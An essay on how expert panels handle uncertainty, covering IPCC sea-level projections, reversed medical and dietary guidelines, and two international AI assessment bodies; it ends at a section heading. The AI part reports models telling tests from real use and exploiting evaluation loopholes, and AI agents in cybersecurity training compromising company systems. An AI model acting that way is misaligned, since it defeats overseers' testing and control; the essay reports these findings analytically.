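The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the list suggests. Melting ice sheets and warmer oceans both raise sea levels, so an error in estimating either also affects the sea-level figures. Several of the studies used much the same data, as Brysse and colleagues partly acknowledge, and most covered less than 20 years. Oppenheimer was an author of all three papers that make the case against the 2007 report, so they are not independent.

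Projections of ice loss could also be too low simply because the models are incomplete. A model that lacks a process that makes ice flow faster will project too little loss, however cautious its users are. Caution could still affect how authors handle the gap, but readers can't tell from a low projection alone whether it resulted from caution or an incomplete model.

### Testing it against other projections

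Global temperature is the best test for a general bias because it is the IPCC's most prominent projection. In 2007 the IPCC compared its earlier projections for 1990 to 2005, which ranged from 0.15°C to 0.3°C per decade, with the observed warming of about 0.2°C per decade. Rahmstorf and two colleagues later found that the 2001 and 2007 warming projections were accurate but that sea level had risen about 60% faster than the central projections, according to Skeptical Science's *Rahmstorf et al. Validate IPCC Temperature Projections, Find Sea Level Rise Underestimated*. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) found that most models dating back to the 1970s had projected warming well, especially after allowing for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

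If scientists generally shied away from drama, warming should have come in consistently above their projections, and it did not.

Even the sea-level record is mixed. In 1996 the IPCC's best estimate was that the sea would rise almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and it rose about 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025). But the IPCC had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated something else by about 1 cm, and the total was partly right by luck. Camargo found in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* that newer regional projections agreed with observations across 96% of the ocean's area, but tended to overestimate the rise from added water, including melted ice.

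These tests compare central estimates over a few decades, so they reveal little about whether the IPCC's ranges are wide enough for 2100. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018) found that most high-emission projections from individual studies exceeded the IPCC's upper estimates, partly because the studies often reported wider probability ranges. A study's 95th percentile will normally be higher than the top of the IPCC's "likely" range, even if the study's team and the IPCC agree completely.

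Some of the newest climate models available for the Sixth Assessment warmed faster than the historical record and other evidence supported. Instead of averaging all the models, the Sixth Assessment used several kinds of evidence to assess future warming, which reduced the influence of the hot ones. It also narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity, raising the low end by a full degree and lowering the high end by only half a degree. That change is hard to explain as a fear of alarming results, though a critic could call the reduced influence of the hot models an example of least drama.

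Other critics think climate assessments have exaggerated the risk through their choice of emissions scenarios. Before the 2008 financial crisis, emissions were following the IPCC's high-end scenarios, and Brysse and colleagues counted this as an underestimate. But in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the highest-emission scenario, which assumed a huge expansion of coal, had become unlikely and that researchers should stop presenting it as "business as usual".

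Both sets of critics can be right, because an emissions scenario is an assumption about what people will do, not a forecast of how the climate will respond. In the Sixth Assessment, the top of the main sea-level range is 1.01 metres under very high emissions and 0.76 metres under intermediate emissions. A newspaper that quoted only the higher figure could overstate the risk from emissions while understating the risk from ice.

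Alarming claims sometimes get into IPCC reports, as the Himalayan glacier error showed. The evidence supports the view that the IPCC has been too cautious about ice, particularly in its numerical ranges, but not about global warming in general. This is a narrower criticism than Brysse and colleagues made.

### Caution and credibility

Defenders of caution argue that experts who raise a false alarm may be ignored when the danger is real. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a severe ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than they expected and the hole did not appear. Newspapers accused them of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would wait for "a complete story" before issuing another press release. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses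 about future climate change were often worse than the figures in IPCC reports.

His account is the most direct evidence that authors understate their views, although it is one person's impression. The NASA case shows that the fear is reasonable. But caution did not protect the IPCC in 2007, when commentators used its incomplete range as evidence that earlier warnings had been hype.

Caution is also harmful when underestimating a danger does more damage than overestimating it. Suppose a town plans to build a sea wall, and each centimetre of missing height will cost nine times as much as each unnecessary centimetre. The cheapest wall, on average, is one that the sea has a 10% chance of exceeding. If the two errors cost the same, the cheapest wall is at the median, which the sea has a 50% chance of exceeding.

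Scientists still shouldn't inflate their estimates. Doing so could damage their credibility, and an engineer who adds a safety margin to an inflated figure counts the same risk twice. Other users may be harmed more by an overestimate than by an underestimate. But concern for credibility doesn't justify leaving out the upper tail. The town needs an honest account of it, which the 2007 table didn't provide.

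### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to report the spread of views. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the 2007 IPCC authors could have published the range of possible numbers and stated openly that they disagreed. Curry, who usually criticizes the IPCC from the other side, wanted much the same. She would include every plausible scenario, even rough calculations, with a judgment of its likelihood where possible, and would have authors explain what had changed since the last report. Since people with such different views of climate risk want the same remedy, it is probably not a way to make reports more alarming. The difficulty is deciding which estimates are plausible enough to include, because one careless calculation can make a range too wide to be useful.

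Treating worst cases separately keeps a speculative figure from distorting the main range. The Sixth Assessment did this with its storyline, and van de Wal and colleagues (2022) did it by working with practitioners on high-end sea-level estimates for people who have to plan for them. Journalists may quote the worst case without its label, so authors should print it beside the main range and explain what would have to happen for it to come true.

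In a passage excerpted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed more short reports on particular risks such as ice sheets, perhaps by rival groups of experts. They thought full assessments might be needed only once a decade. Rival teams would expose assumptions that a single group shares, but the people choosing the teams could also manufacture a disagreement, as critics of the Climate Working Group might point out.

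Assessment bodies should publish minority findings, which the rules of the National Academies and the IPCC already allow. A minority finding is most useful if it includes a number and the evidence for it. In 2007, a few specialists could have written that they expected the ice sheets to add more than 20 cm to sea level and explained why. Coastal planners could then have weighed their argument, while the other authors kept the range they were willing to defend.

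## Consensus statements that were later overturned

The IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise allowed too little for ice loss. Other panels have been overconfident, recommending treatments or diets that later trials showed to be useless or harmful. People who distrust experts often cite the few famous cases, but these don't show how common such mistakes are.

### How often recommendations change

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) followed 619 recommendations through two successive editions of 11 American heart guidelines. All were in the top class, meaning that doctors should use the treatment or procedure. In the later edition, 80% remained, 9% were downgraded or reversed, and 11% were left out.

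Recommendations with better evidence lasted longer. The next edition kept 90.5% of those backed by several randomised trials, 81% of those backed by one trial or observational data, and 74% of those backed only by opinion. Many of the rest were omitted rather than downgraded or reversed. According to the medical journal NEJM, 3.8% of the recommendations backed by several trials were downgraded or reversed.

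Whether a recommendation stayed in the later edition is an imperfect test of whether it was right. The same societies wrote both editions, and they could keep a mistaken recommendation because nobody had tested it, or drop a sound one because it had become too obvious to include.

Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, measured how quickly guidelines become outdated. They surveyed the original panel members and searched for new evidence on 17 of the US agency's guidelines. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and they could not reach a conclusion on one. They estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years, and advised checking them every three years. But a guideline can become outdated because a better drug arrives, even if it was correct when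 the panel wrote it.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) looked for "medical reversals", established practices that a trial finds no better than doing less or using an older treatment. One example is the tight stockings that stroke guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots in the leg. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore them had clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more skin and other problems.

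A search of medical journals found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. Nearly half of those trials tested new treatments, so they could not overturn an established practice. Among the 1,644 that did test an established practice, 24% were reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a similar search of cancer journals, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

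These figures don't measure how much of medical practice is wrong, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if doctors used it at all outside trials, which means many of the 396 practices never had a consensus behind them. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the reversals, and most of the rest had either an inconclusive review or no review.

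Some of the listed reversals are doubtful. One is breast cancer screening for women in their forties, listed because of a trial in which screened women had 17% fewer deaths from the disease. The confidence interval ran from 34% fewer deaths to 4% more, so the trial did not show that screening fails to reduce deaths. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening from age 40.

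Neuman found that about one in ten recommendations in heart guidelines was downgraded or reversed by the next edition. Of these estimates, this is probably the best guide to how often an ordinary strong recommendation is overturned.

### Hormone therapy after menopause

Women's oestrogen levels fall at menopause, and doctors have long prescribed oestrogen for symptoms such as hot flushes. Women who still have a uterus usually take a second hormone, a progestogen, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the uterine lining.

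By the early 1990s, many doctors thought that taking hormones after menopause prevented heart disease. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reports that observational studies had suggested that women who took hormones had 40% to 50% less heart disease. Hormones also improved women's cholesterol, which seemed to explain how they protected the heart.

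In December 1992 the American College of Physicians issued guidelines on using hormones to prevent disease. A team led by Deborah Grady had pooled the studies for the guidelines. In a background paper, the team concluded that doctors should probably recommend hormones to women who had had a hysterectomy and to those with heart disease or a high risk of it. The team found the best course for other women unclear.

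In their 1993 review of the college's work, *Guidelines For Postmenopausal Preventive Hormone Therapy*, Moy and Realini pointed out that the college's estimates came entirely from observational studies. They warned that women who took hormones might simply be more health-conscious than women who didn't. They still thought there could be reasons to give hormones to women who had had a stroke, because the drugs did not appear to raise the risk of stroke.

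Other official advice was more cautious. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Postmenopausal Hormone Prophylaxis* (1996) recommended only that doctors discuss the benefits and risks. But many doctors and patients went further than the guidelines. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Health Outcomes*, by Manson, Chlebowski and colleagues, reports that by 2002 at least 40% of postmenopausal American women were taking hormones, some for symptoms and some for prevention.

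#### The trials

Grady also helped run the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS), the first large trial of whether hormones protected the heart. *Randomized Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin for Secondary Prevention* (Hulley, Grady and colleagues, 1998) reported the results. The researchers had randomly assigned 2,763 women with heart disease to combined hormones or a placebo. After about four years, 172 women on hormones and 176 on placebo had suffered a heart attack or died of heart disease.

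The hormones had improved a proxy outcome, lowering "bad" cholesterol by 11% and raising "good" cholesterol by 10%, but had not improved the outcome that mattered. Commenting in *The Heart and Estrogen/Progestin Replacement Study (HERS)*, the specialist Leon Speroff called the result surprising, given the "overwhelming" observational evidence. Many hoped that healthy women would still benefit.

The Women's Health Initiative tested this in 16,608 mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79. The researchers stopped the trial of combined hormones in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because breast cancer had increased and the harms outweighed the benefits. In 2004 they stopped a parallel trial of oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. Manson and colleagues later published fuller figures for both trials. The table shows the extra or avoided cases for every 10,000 women taking hormones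 for a year.

| Outcome | Combined hormones | Oestrogen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 6 more | 3 fewer |
| Stroke | 9 more | 11 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 9 more | 4 more |
| Breast cancer | 9 more | 7 fewer |
| Bowel cancer | 6 fewer | 2 more |
| Hip fracture | 6 fewer | 6 fewer |
| Death from any cause | 1 fewer | 3 more |
| Overall index of serious events | 20 more | 4 more |

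Overall, combined hormones caused about one extra serious event a year for every 500 women. That risk is small for someone with severe hot flushes, but not worth taking for a healthy woman who uses the drug only to prevent disease.

The trial's evidence against a 40% reduction in heart disease was much stronger than its evidence of harm to the heart. The 2002 paper reported a 29% higher risk of heart disease with combined hormones. With more complete records, the estimated increase fell to 18%, with a confidence interval from 5% lower to 45% higher.

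#### Why the earlier studies were wrong

Suppose that hormones have no effect on the heart, and that the risk of a heart attack over some period is 2% for health-conscious women and 6% for other women. If 80% of hormone users and 30% of non-users are health-conscious, the average risk is 2.8% for users and 4.8% for non-users. Users have a 42% lower risk only because more of them are health-conscious.

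Adjusting for known differences, such as smoking, removes only part of that gap.

The timing of recruitment may also have misled researchers. In the first year of HERS, 57 women on hormones had heart events, compared with 38 on placebo, and the pattern later reversed. An observational study that recruits women who have already taken hormones for years will miss those who had a heart attack soon after starting.

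#### The second revision

Women in the trials were 63 on average, but most women who want treatment for hot flushes are about ten years younger. Manson and colleagues therefore also reported the results by age, again per 10,000 women a year:

| Age at start | Combined: heart disease | Combined: overall index | Oestrogen alone: heart disease | Oestrogen alone: overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
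| 50–59 | 5 more | 12 more | 11 fewer | 19 fewer |
| 60–69 | No difference | 22 more | 3 fewer | 1 fewer |
| 70–79 | 19 more | 38 more | 7 more | 51 more |

Younger women did better on oestrogen alone than older women did. The effect of combined hormones on heart disease showed no clear trend with age. Manson and colleagues ran many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

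From 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all these menopausal hormone products, including low-dose vaginal creams, which the trials had not tested. The box eventually covered heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. In November 2025 the FDA (2025) asked companies to remove those three risks from the box, arguing that the warning deterred women who would benefit. Labels for pills and patches still describe the heart and breast cancer risks elsewhere, and oestrogen-only versions keep a boxed warning about cancer of the uterus. The new labels also include advice to consider treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause.

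The FDA approved the first six new labels in February 2026, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Approves Drug Labeling Changes to 6 Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* (2026). EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports further label changes in October.

Perrone (2025) reported in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that some doctors thought the decision process was flawed. Some official claims also went too far. The US health department's fact sheet, *FDA Initiates Removal of Black Box Warnings*, associated hormones with a 50% lower risk of heart attack. In the Women's Health Initiative, women in their fifties had 45% fewer heart attacks on oestrogen alone but 32% more on combined hormones, which most women need because they still have a uterus. Both estimates were imprecise.

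The change restores hormones as a treatment for symptoms, but the Task Force's 2022 statement still recommends against taking them to prevent heart disease or other chronic diseases. Doctors had first trusted observational studies too much, and then applied the results of a trial of older women too readily to younger ones.

### Dietary fat

In January 1977 a US Senate committee led by George McGovern published *Dietary Goals for the United States*, which advised Americans to cut fat from about 40% of their calories to 30%, limit saturated fat to 10% and eat more carbohydrate. Congressional staff wrote the goals after public hearings, without a systematic review. When scientists asked for more research, McGovern replied that senators could not wait for every last piece of evidence.

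The advice rested on two well-supported claims, that saturated fat raises blood cholesterol and that people with high cholesterol have more heart disease. Few trials had tested the conclusion that eating less fat would therefore prevent heart disease. In 2015 Zoë Harcombe and colleagues pooled the six diet trials available by 1983, which had enrolled 2,467 men. There were 370 deaths in the diet groups and 370 in the comparison groups. The trials did not demonstrate a benefit, but they could not rule out a useful one because they were small, tested different diets and mostly involved men who already had heart disease.

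Experts openly disagreed about dietary fat. In 1980 a National Academies board saw no good reason for healthy people to cut fat. Critics pointed out that some of its members had worked for the food industry.

#### The 1984 conference

In December 1984, the panel at an NIH consensus conference on cholesterol concluded that lowering high blood cholesterol would prevent heart attacks, and considered this established beyond reasonable doubt. It also recommended that everyone over the age of two get no more than 30% of their calories from fat.

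The panel's main new evidence was a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over about seven years, 155 men on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 187 on placebo. Total deaths hardly differed, with 68 on the drug and 71 on placebo. The panel used these results to support a diet for women and children as well as men, although the trial had tested a drug in high-risk men.

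Edward Ahrens, a cholesterol researcher at Rockefeller University, objected in *The Lancet* that nobody had shown the diet would prevent heart disease in the general public. The cardiologist Michael Oliver complained that the organisers had chosen panellists who would predictably want everyone's cholesterol lowered. The program's panels were supposed to be juries of outsiders, but the chairman, Daniel Steinberg, was a leading cholesterol researcher.

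Later trials supported the panel on cholesterol. In 1994 a Scandinavian trial of a statin, a more powerful cholesterol-lowering drug, reported 30% fewer deaths among 4,444 patients with heart disease.

The Women's Health Initiative diet trial, which included nearly 49,000 women, did not support the official advice on total fat. After about eight years, the women advised to eat less fat had almost the same rate of heart disease as the rest (hazard ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.06). The women given this advice had cut fat by about 8 percentage points of their calories, less than planned, so the trial tested a moderate change, but the official advice also called for a moderate change.

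The likely explanation is that the effect of eating less fat depends on which fat people give up and what they eat instead. Someone who replaces olive oil with white bread meets a total-fat target without helping her heart. US guidelines replaced the 30% ceiling with a range of 20% to 35% in 2005. In 2015, the government's expert advisers recommended no limit on total fat, though they kept the 10% limit on saturated fat.

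#### The dispute over saturated fat

A 2020 Cochrane review found that people who ate less saturated fat for at least two years had 17% fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events. It found little or no effect on deaths. The benefit seemed clearest when people replaced saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, found in many vegetable oils.

Sceptics point to the Minnesota Coronary Experiment, which replaced saturated fat with corn oil for thousands of people in hospitals and a nursing home between 1968 and 1973. The participants' cholesterol fell, but researchers who recovered the old data in 2016 found no reduction in deaths. Defenders of the limit on saturated fat answer that most participants followed the diet for less than a year, which is a short time for a disease that develops over decades. The evidence favours replacing some saturated fat with vegetable oils, but it is weaker than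 decades of confident advice suggested.

The US guidelines for 2025 to 2030, issued in January 2026, kept the limit on saturated fat at 10% of calories. They also recommended full-fat dairy and listed butter and beef tallow as cooking options. On 2,000 calories a day, the limit is about 22 grams. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21 grams, before any meat or cheese, so many people who follow the food advice will exceed the limit.

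### Peanuts in infancy

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised against giving peanuts before the age of three to children at high risk of allergy, mainly those with a family history of it. British officials had issued similar advice in 1998. Doctors reasoned that a baby who never ate peanut could not become sensitive to it. The academy acknowledged that conclusive studies were lacking, but thought the advice reasonable. Parents feared the allergy, and waiting seemed harmless.

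In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to delay giving peanuts to children at high risk of allergy. Peanut allergy kept increasing, but the rise may have begun earlier, so it did not show that the advice was the cause. In 2008 the academy withdrew the recommendation because there was too little evidence that delay helped. The same year, Gideon Lack and colleagues reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish schoolchildren in Britain as in Israel, where babies often eat a peanut snack. The two groups had similar ancestry, but their lives differed in many other ways.

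Lack's group then ran a trial called LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy). They enrolled 640 babies aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both, and left out those with a strong reaction to a peanut skin test. Half the families fed their children peanut regularly until age five, and the other half avoided it.

| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five: avoided peanut | Allergic at five: ate peanut | Relative reduction |
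|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 13.7% | 1.9% | 86% |
| Weakly positive | 35.3% | 10.6% | 70% |

Among babies with a negative allergy test, eating peanut prevented about one peanut allergy for every eight or nine children who ate it. In 2017 a US expert panel recommended giving peanut to the highest-risk babies at 4 to 6 months, usually after an allergy test. A 2025 study of American paediatric records found that new peanut allergy diagnoses had since fallen by more than 40%, although other changes may have contributed.

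In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergy avoid peanuts until age three. It took eight years to withdraw the advice, and another nine passed before official US guidance recommended giving these children peanut foods in infancy. Doctors had considered avoidance the safe choice, so they demanded little evidence for it. If a panel had called the advice an untested guess, researchers might have run a trial sooner.

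### Whether evidence ratings gave warning

In all three cases, someone said at the time that the evidence was weak: Moy and Realini for hormones, Ahrens for the low-fat diet, and the academy itself for peanuts. More generally, Neuman found that recommendations based on opinion were more than twice as likely to be dropped or changed as those based on several trials.

A low rating is still a poor reason to ignore a recommendation, because the next edition kept 74% of the opinion-based ones. Doctors also could not manage without them, since only 3% to 9% of recommendations in several fields of heart medicine have top-level evidence, according to *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*.

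GRADE might not have prevented the hormone mistake either. Observational evidence starts at low certainty, but some studies before HERS reported effects large enough to raise that rating, with as many as 80% fewer heart events among women who took hormones. A panel relying on those studies could have reached moderate certainty for a benefit that the trial did not find. The warning about healthier users was more useful than any single grade because it gave a reason the estimate could be wrong.

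### Living guidelines

Most guideline panels disband after publishing, and years pass before anyone appoints another. A living guideline has a standing panel and staff who search for new studies at short intervals, often monthly, and add them to the existing meta-analysis. If a new trial could change a recommendation, the panel meets to reconsider only that recommendation and publishes a dated revision.

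During the Covid-19 pandemic, WHO used this method for drug treatments. In November 2020 its panel conditionally advised against giving the antiviral remdesivir to hospital patients. In 2022, after more trials, it conditionally recommended the drug for mildly ill people at high risk, and later for some severely ill patients.

Some organisations use a partial version. *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients* (2016) describes the American heart societies' guidelines as "living documents". The societies review new data twice a year but generally publish full revisions every five years.

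Constant updating is expensive, and doctors may stop following advice that changes every few months. A panel that rechecks the pooled result after every trial, and acts as soon as it looks significant, will also be misled by chance more often than a panel that checks once. Panels can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how large or certain a change must be before they revise their advice.

A panel maintaining a living guideline on hormones could have revised it after HERS in 1998, four years before the Women's Health Initiative results. A panel doing the same for diet could have reconsidered the total-fat target soon after the 2006 trial. A living guideline would have helped much less with peanut advice, because the decisive trial was not published until 2015. When the evidence is missing, a panel can help by naming the trial that would settle the question and asking someone to fund it.

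## International expert assessments of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) changes so quickly that much of a report that takes years to write could be out of date by publication. Governments have therefore backed two international assessments intended to appear about once a year, the International AI Safety Report and the reports of a United Nations panel. Independent experts write both, and governments do not approve the text.

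### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* began with the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments attending wanted a shared account of what research showed about advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work. According to the UK government (2024), an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full report in February 2026.

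The International AI Safety Report covers "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and programming. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to complement the UN panel's work.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives its chair far more power than any IPCC author has. He chooses the writers, sets the scope and has the final say on the wording. The government wrote these rules for the first report, but the chair still had ultimate responsibility for the 2026 edition.

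More than 30 people wrote that edition, and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies and an advisory panel, and made the changes they thought appropriate. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make many of the systems under assessment. Their staff could correct mistakes that outsiders would miss, but could also press for milder wording. Unlike the IPCC's rules, the British rules do not require the writers to publish reviewers' comments and the replies to them.

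The advisory panel consists of nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. They give only technical feedback. If they disagree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects to the near-final text can have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix. Many nominees on the UK government's July 2025 list were officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI, though Japan nominated a Sony executive. The list also included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 edition names no American nominee, even though American companies develop many of the leading systems.

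The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a suitable long-term international home.

The report's heavy reliance on Bengio's judgement seems a bigger weakness than the influence British officials could have through the secretariat. He has often warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. The National Academies would balance such a public position with an opposing one. The contributors to the 2026 edition include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually, but readers can't tell how much either man changed the text.

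A disclaimer in the International AI Safety Report states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, any supporting government, or its chair, Yoshua Bengio. Readers therefore cannot assume that its 100 contributors endorse it, which makes it closer to a large literature review with one responsible editor than to a consensus statement.

### How the report expresses uncertainty

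The executive summary of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the future of AI in ordinary words rather than calibrated language. It says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. An official can't tell whether "plausibly" means a 5% chance or a 50% chance. The 2026 edition did add more specific scenarios and forecasts, using research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

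When IPCC authors can't estimate a probability, they still rate the evidence and the agreement among experts. The AI report could do the same instead of giving a made-up probability, which would be worse than none. An official would learn more from "limited evidence, low agreement" than from "plausible".

Experts disagree most about "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not cause this, but described opinion about the next several years as sharply divided. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report describes the dispute honestly, but does not say how many experts held each view or what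 evidence might change their minds.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous capability before releasing a model. In GRADE's terms, test results have become more indirect evidence, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently with real users.

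The figures in the report also age quickly. Between the two editions, the length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete rose from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour, and it has risen much further since. (An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision.)

### The UN panel and its rules

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without prescribing policy, and may add short "thematic briefs". Their remit excludes military uses of AI.

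More than 2,600 people applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The UN Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

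The General Assembly's resolution gave the panel few working rules:

| Subject | What the resolution provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Members synthesise existing research rigorously | How to select studies and grade them |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates disclose all conflicts, and members keep disclosing them | Who checks the disclosures, whether to publish them, and when a member must step aside |
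| Dissent | Nothing | What counts as consensus and how to record a minority view |
| Review | Members may consult outside experts informally | Whether outsiders must review a draft |

Governments and UN officials do not review or approve the panel's findings. Members promise not to take instructions from any government. UN staff help with editing and drafting but answer to the panel on content.

### A report in four months and a brief in three

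The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and do not expect anyone to endorse every point. They planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York that May.

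The most useful part may be a list of questions the panel cannot yet answer confidently. For example, the members do not know whether time savings on individual tasks will add up to growth across the economy. They think AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but they consider the risk of a deliberate pandemic poorly understood.

The executive summary is harder to interpret on control. It reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A doctor used to GRADE would take "may" as a sign of low certainty, while a reader used to IPCC reports would expect a probability, which the warning doesn't include.

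The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief even faster. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel's brief on the incident appeared on 21 September as an "advance unedited version". In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a web page introducing the brief, the panel promises to post updates and keep the earlier versions available.

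The members drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research. They listed possible responses from fields such as aviation and nuclear power without recommending any. They gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, which was sensible, since one incident can't show how often such incidents happen. They also pointed out that stopping these agents does not prove that people could control more capable ones, though the incident does not rule that out.

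Publishing an unedited version of the brief let the panel inform governments while they were still discussing the incident. But a later correction may reach fewer readers than the original did, a risk the National Academies avoid by keeping drafts private.

### Company ties and unsettled procedures

Tony Oweke pointed out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* in June 2026 that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The resolution allows at most two members from any one employer but does not limit the total from industry.

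Four members can't outvote the other 36, and company researchers probably know things about the newest systems that nobody else does. The bigger problem is that the resolution has no recusal rule, so it does not stop a member from helping to write about her own employer's products.

Oweke explains that the procedures are vague because governments couldn't agree on detailed ones. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. At the IPCC, all the member governments meet to set the rules, whereas the UN panel's elected leaders have to devise their own while also writing reports. Oweke still thinks this freedom could be an advantage, and sees no other institution with the same combination of scope, representation and standing.

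In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the preliminary report did not resolve these doubts. They complained that the panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. They also said it had not published declarations of members' interests or explained how it chose topics and handled disagreement. They asked the panel to publish all of this information, use calibrated language and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest.

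An article that Virginia Dignum co-wrote for Tech Policy Press stressed that its writers had no evidence that donors or companies had captured the panel. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the panel. Tech Policy Press has itself received money from the Omidyar Network, so a donor's name alone is poor evidence of influence.

Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the panel warned about developers testing their own systems, yet relied on evidence from developers and closely connected organisations. The criticism is partly fair. One of their examples, how quickly AI agents are managing longer tasks, rests on research by METR, which is not a developer. But for many facts about the newest systems, the developer is the only source. The panel could at least mark the findings that depend on developers' evidence.

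Ahmed (2026) reported in September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A past donation to a company is a less direct tie than a salary from it, but a donor who still has a stake in its success could have an interest in the panel's conclusions.

The *FAQ* defends the panel's independence in general terms, stating that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, praised the preliminary report as "independent science, drawn from every region, and available to every government". Neither statement lets outsiders check a particular member's ties. The IPCC also keeps individual disclosures confidential, but Tucker and colleagues note that a standing committee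 reviews them.

### Whether the panel hides developers' responsibility

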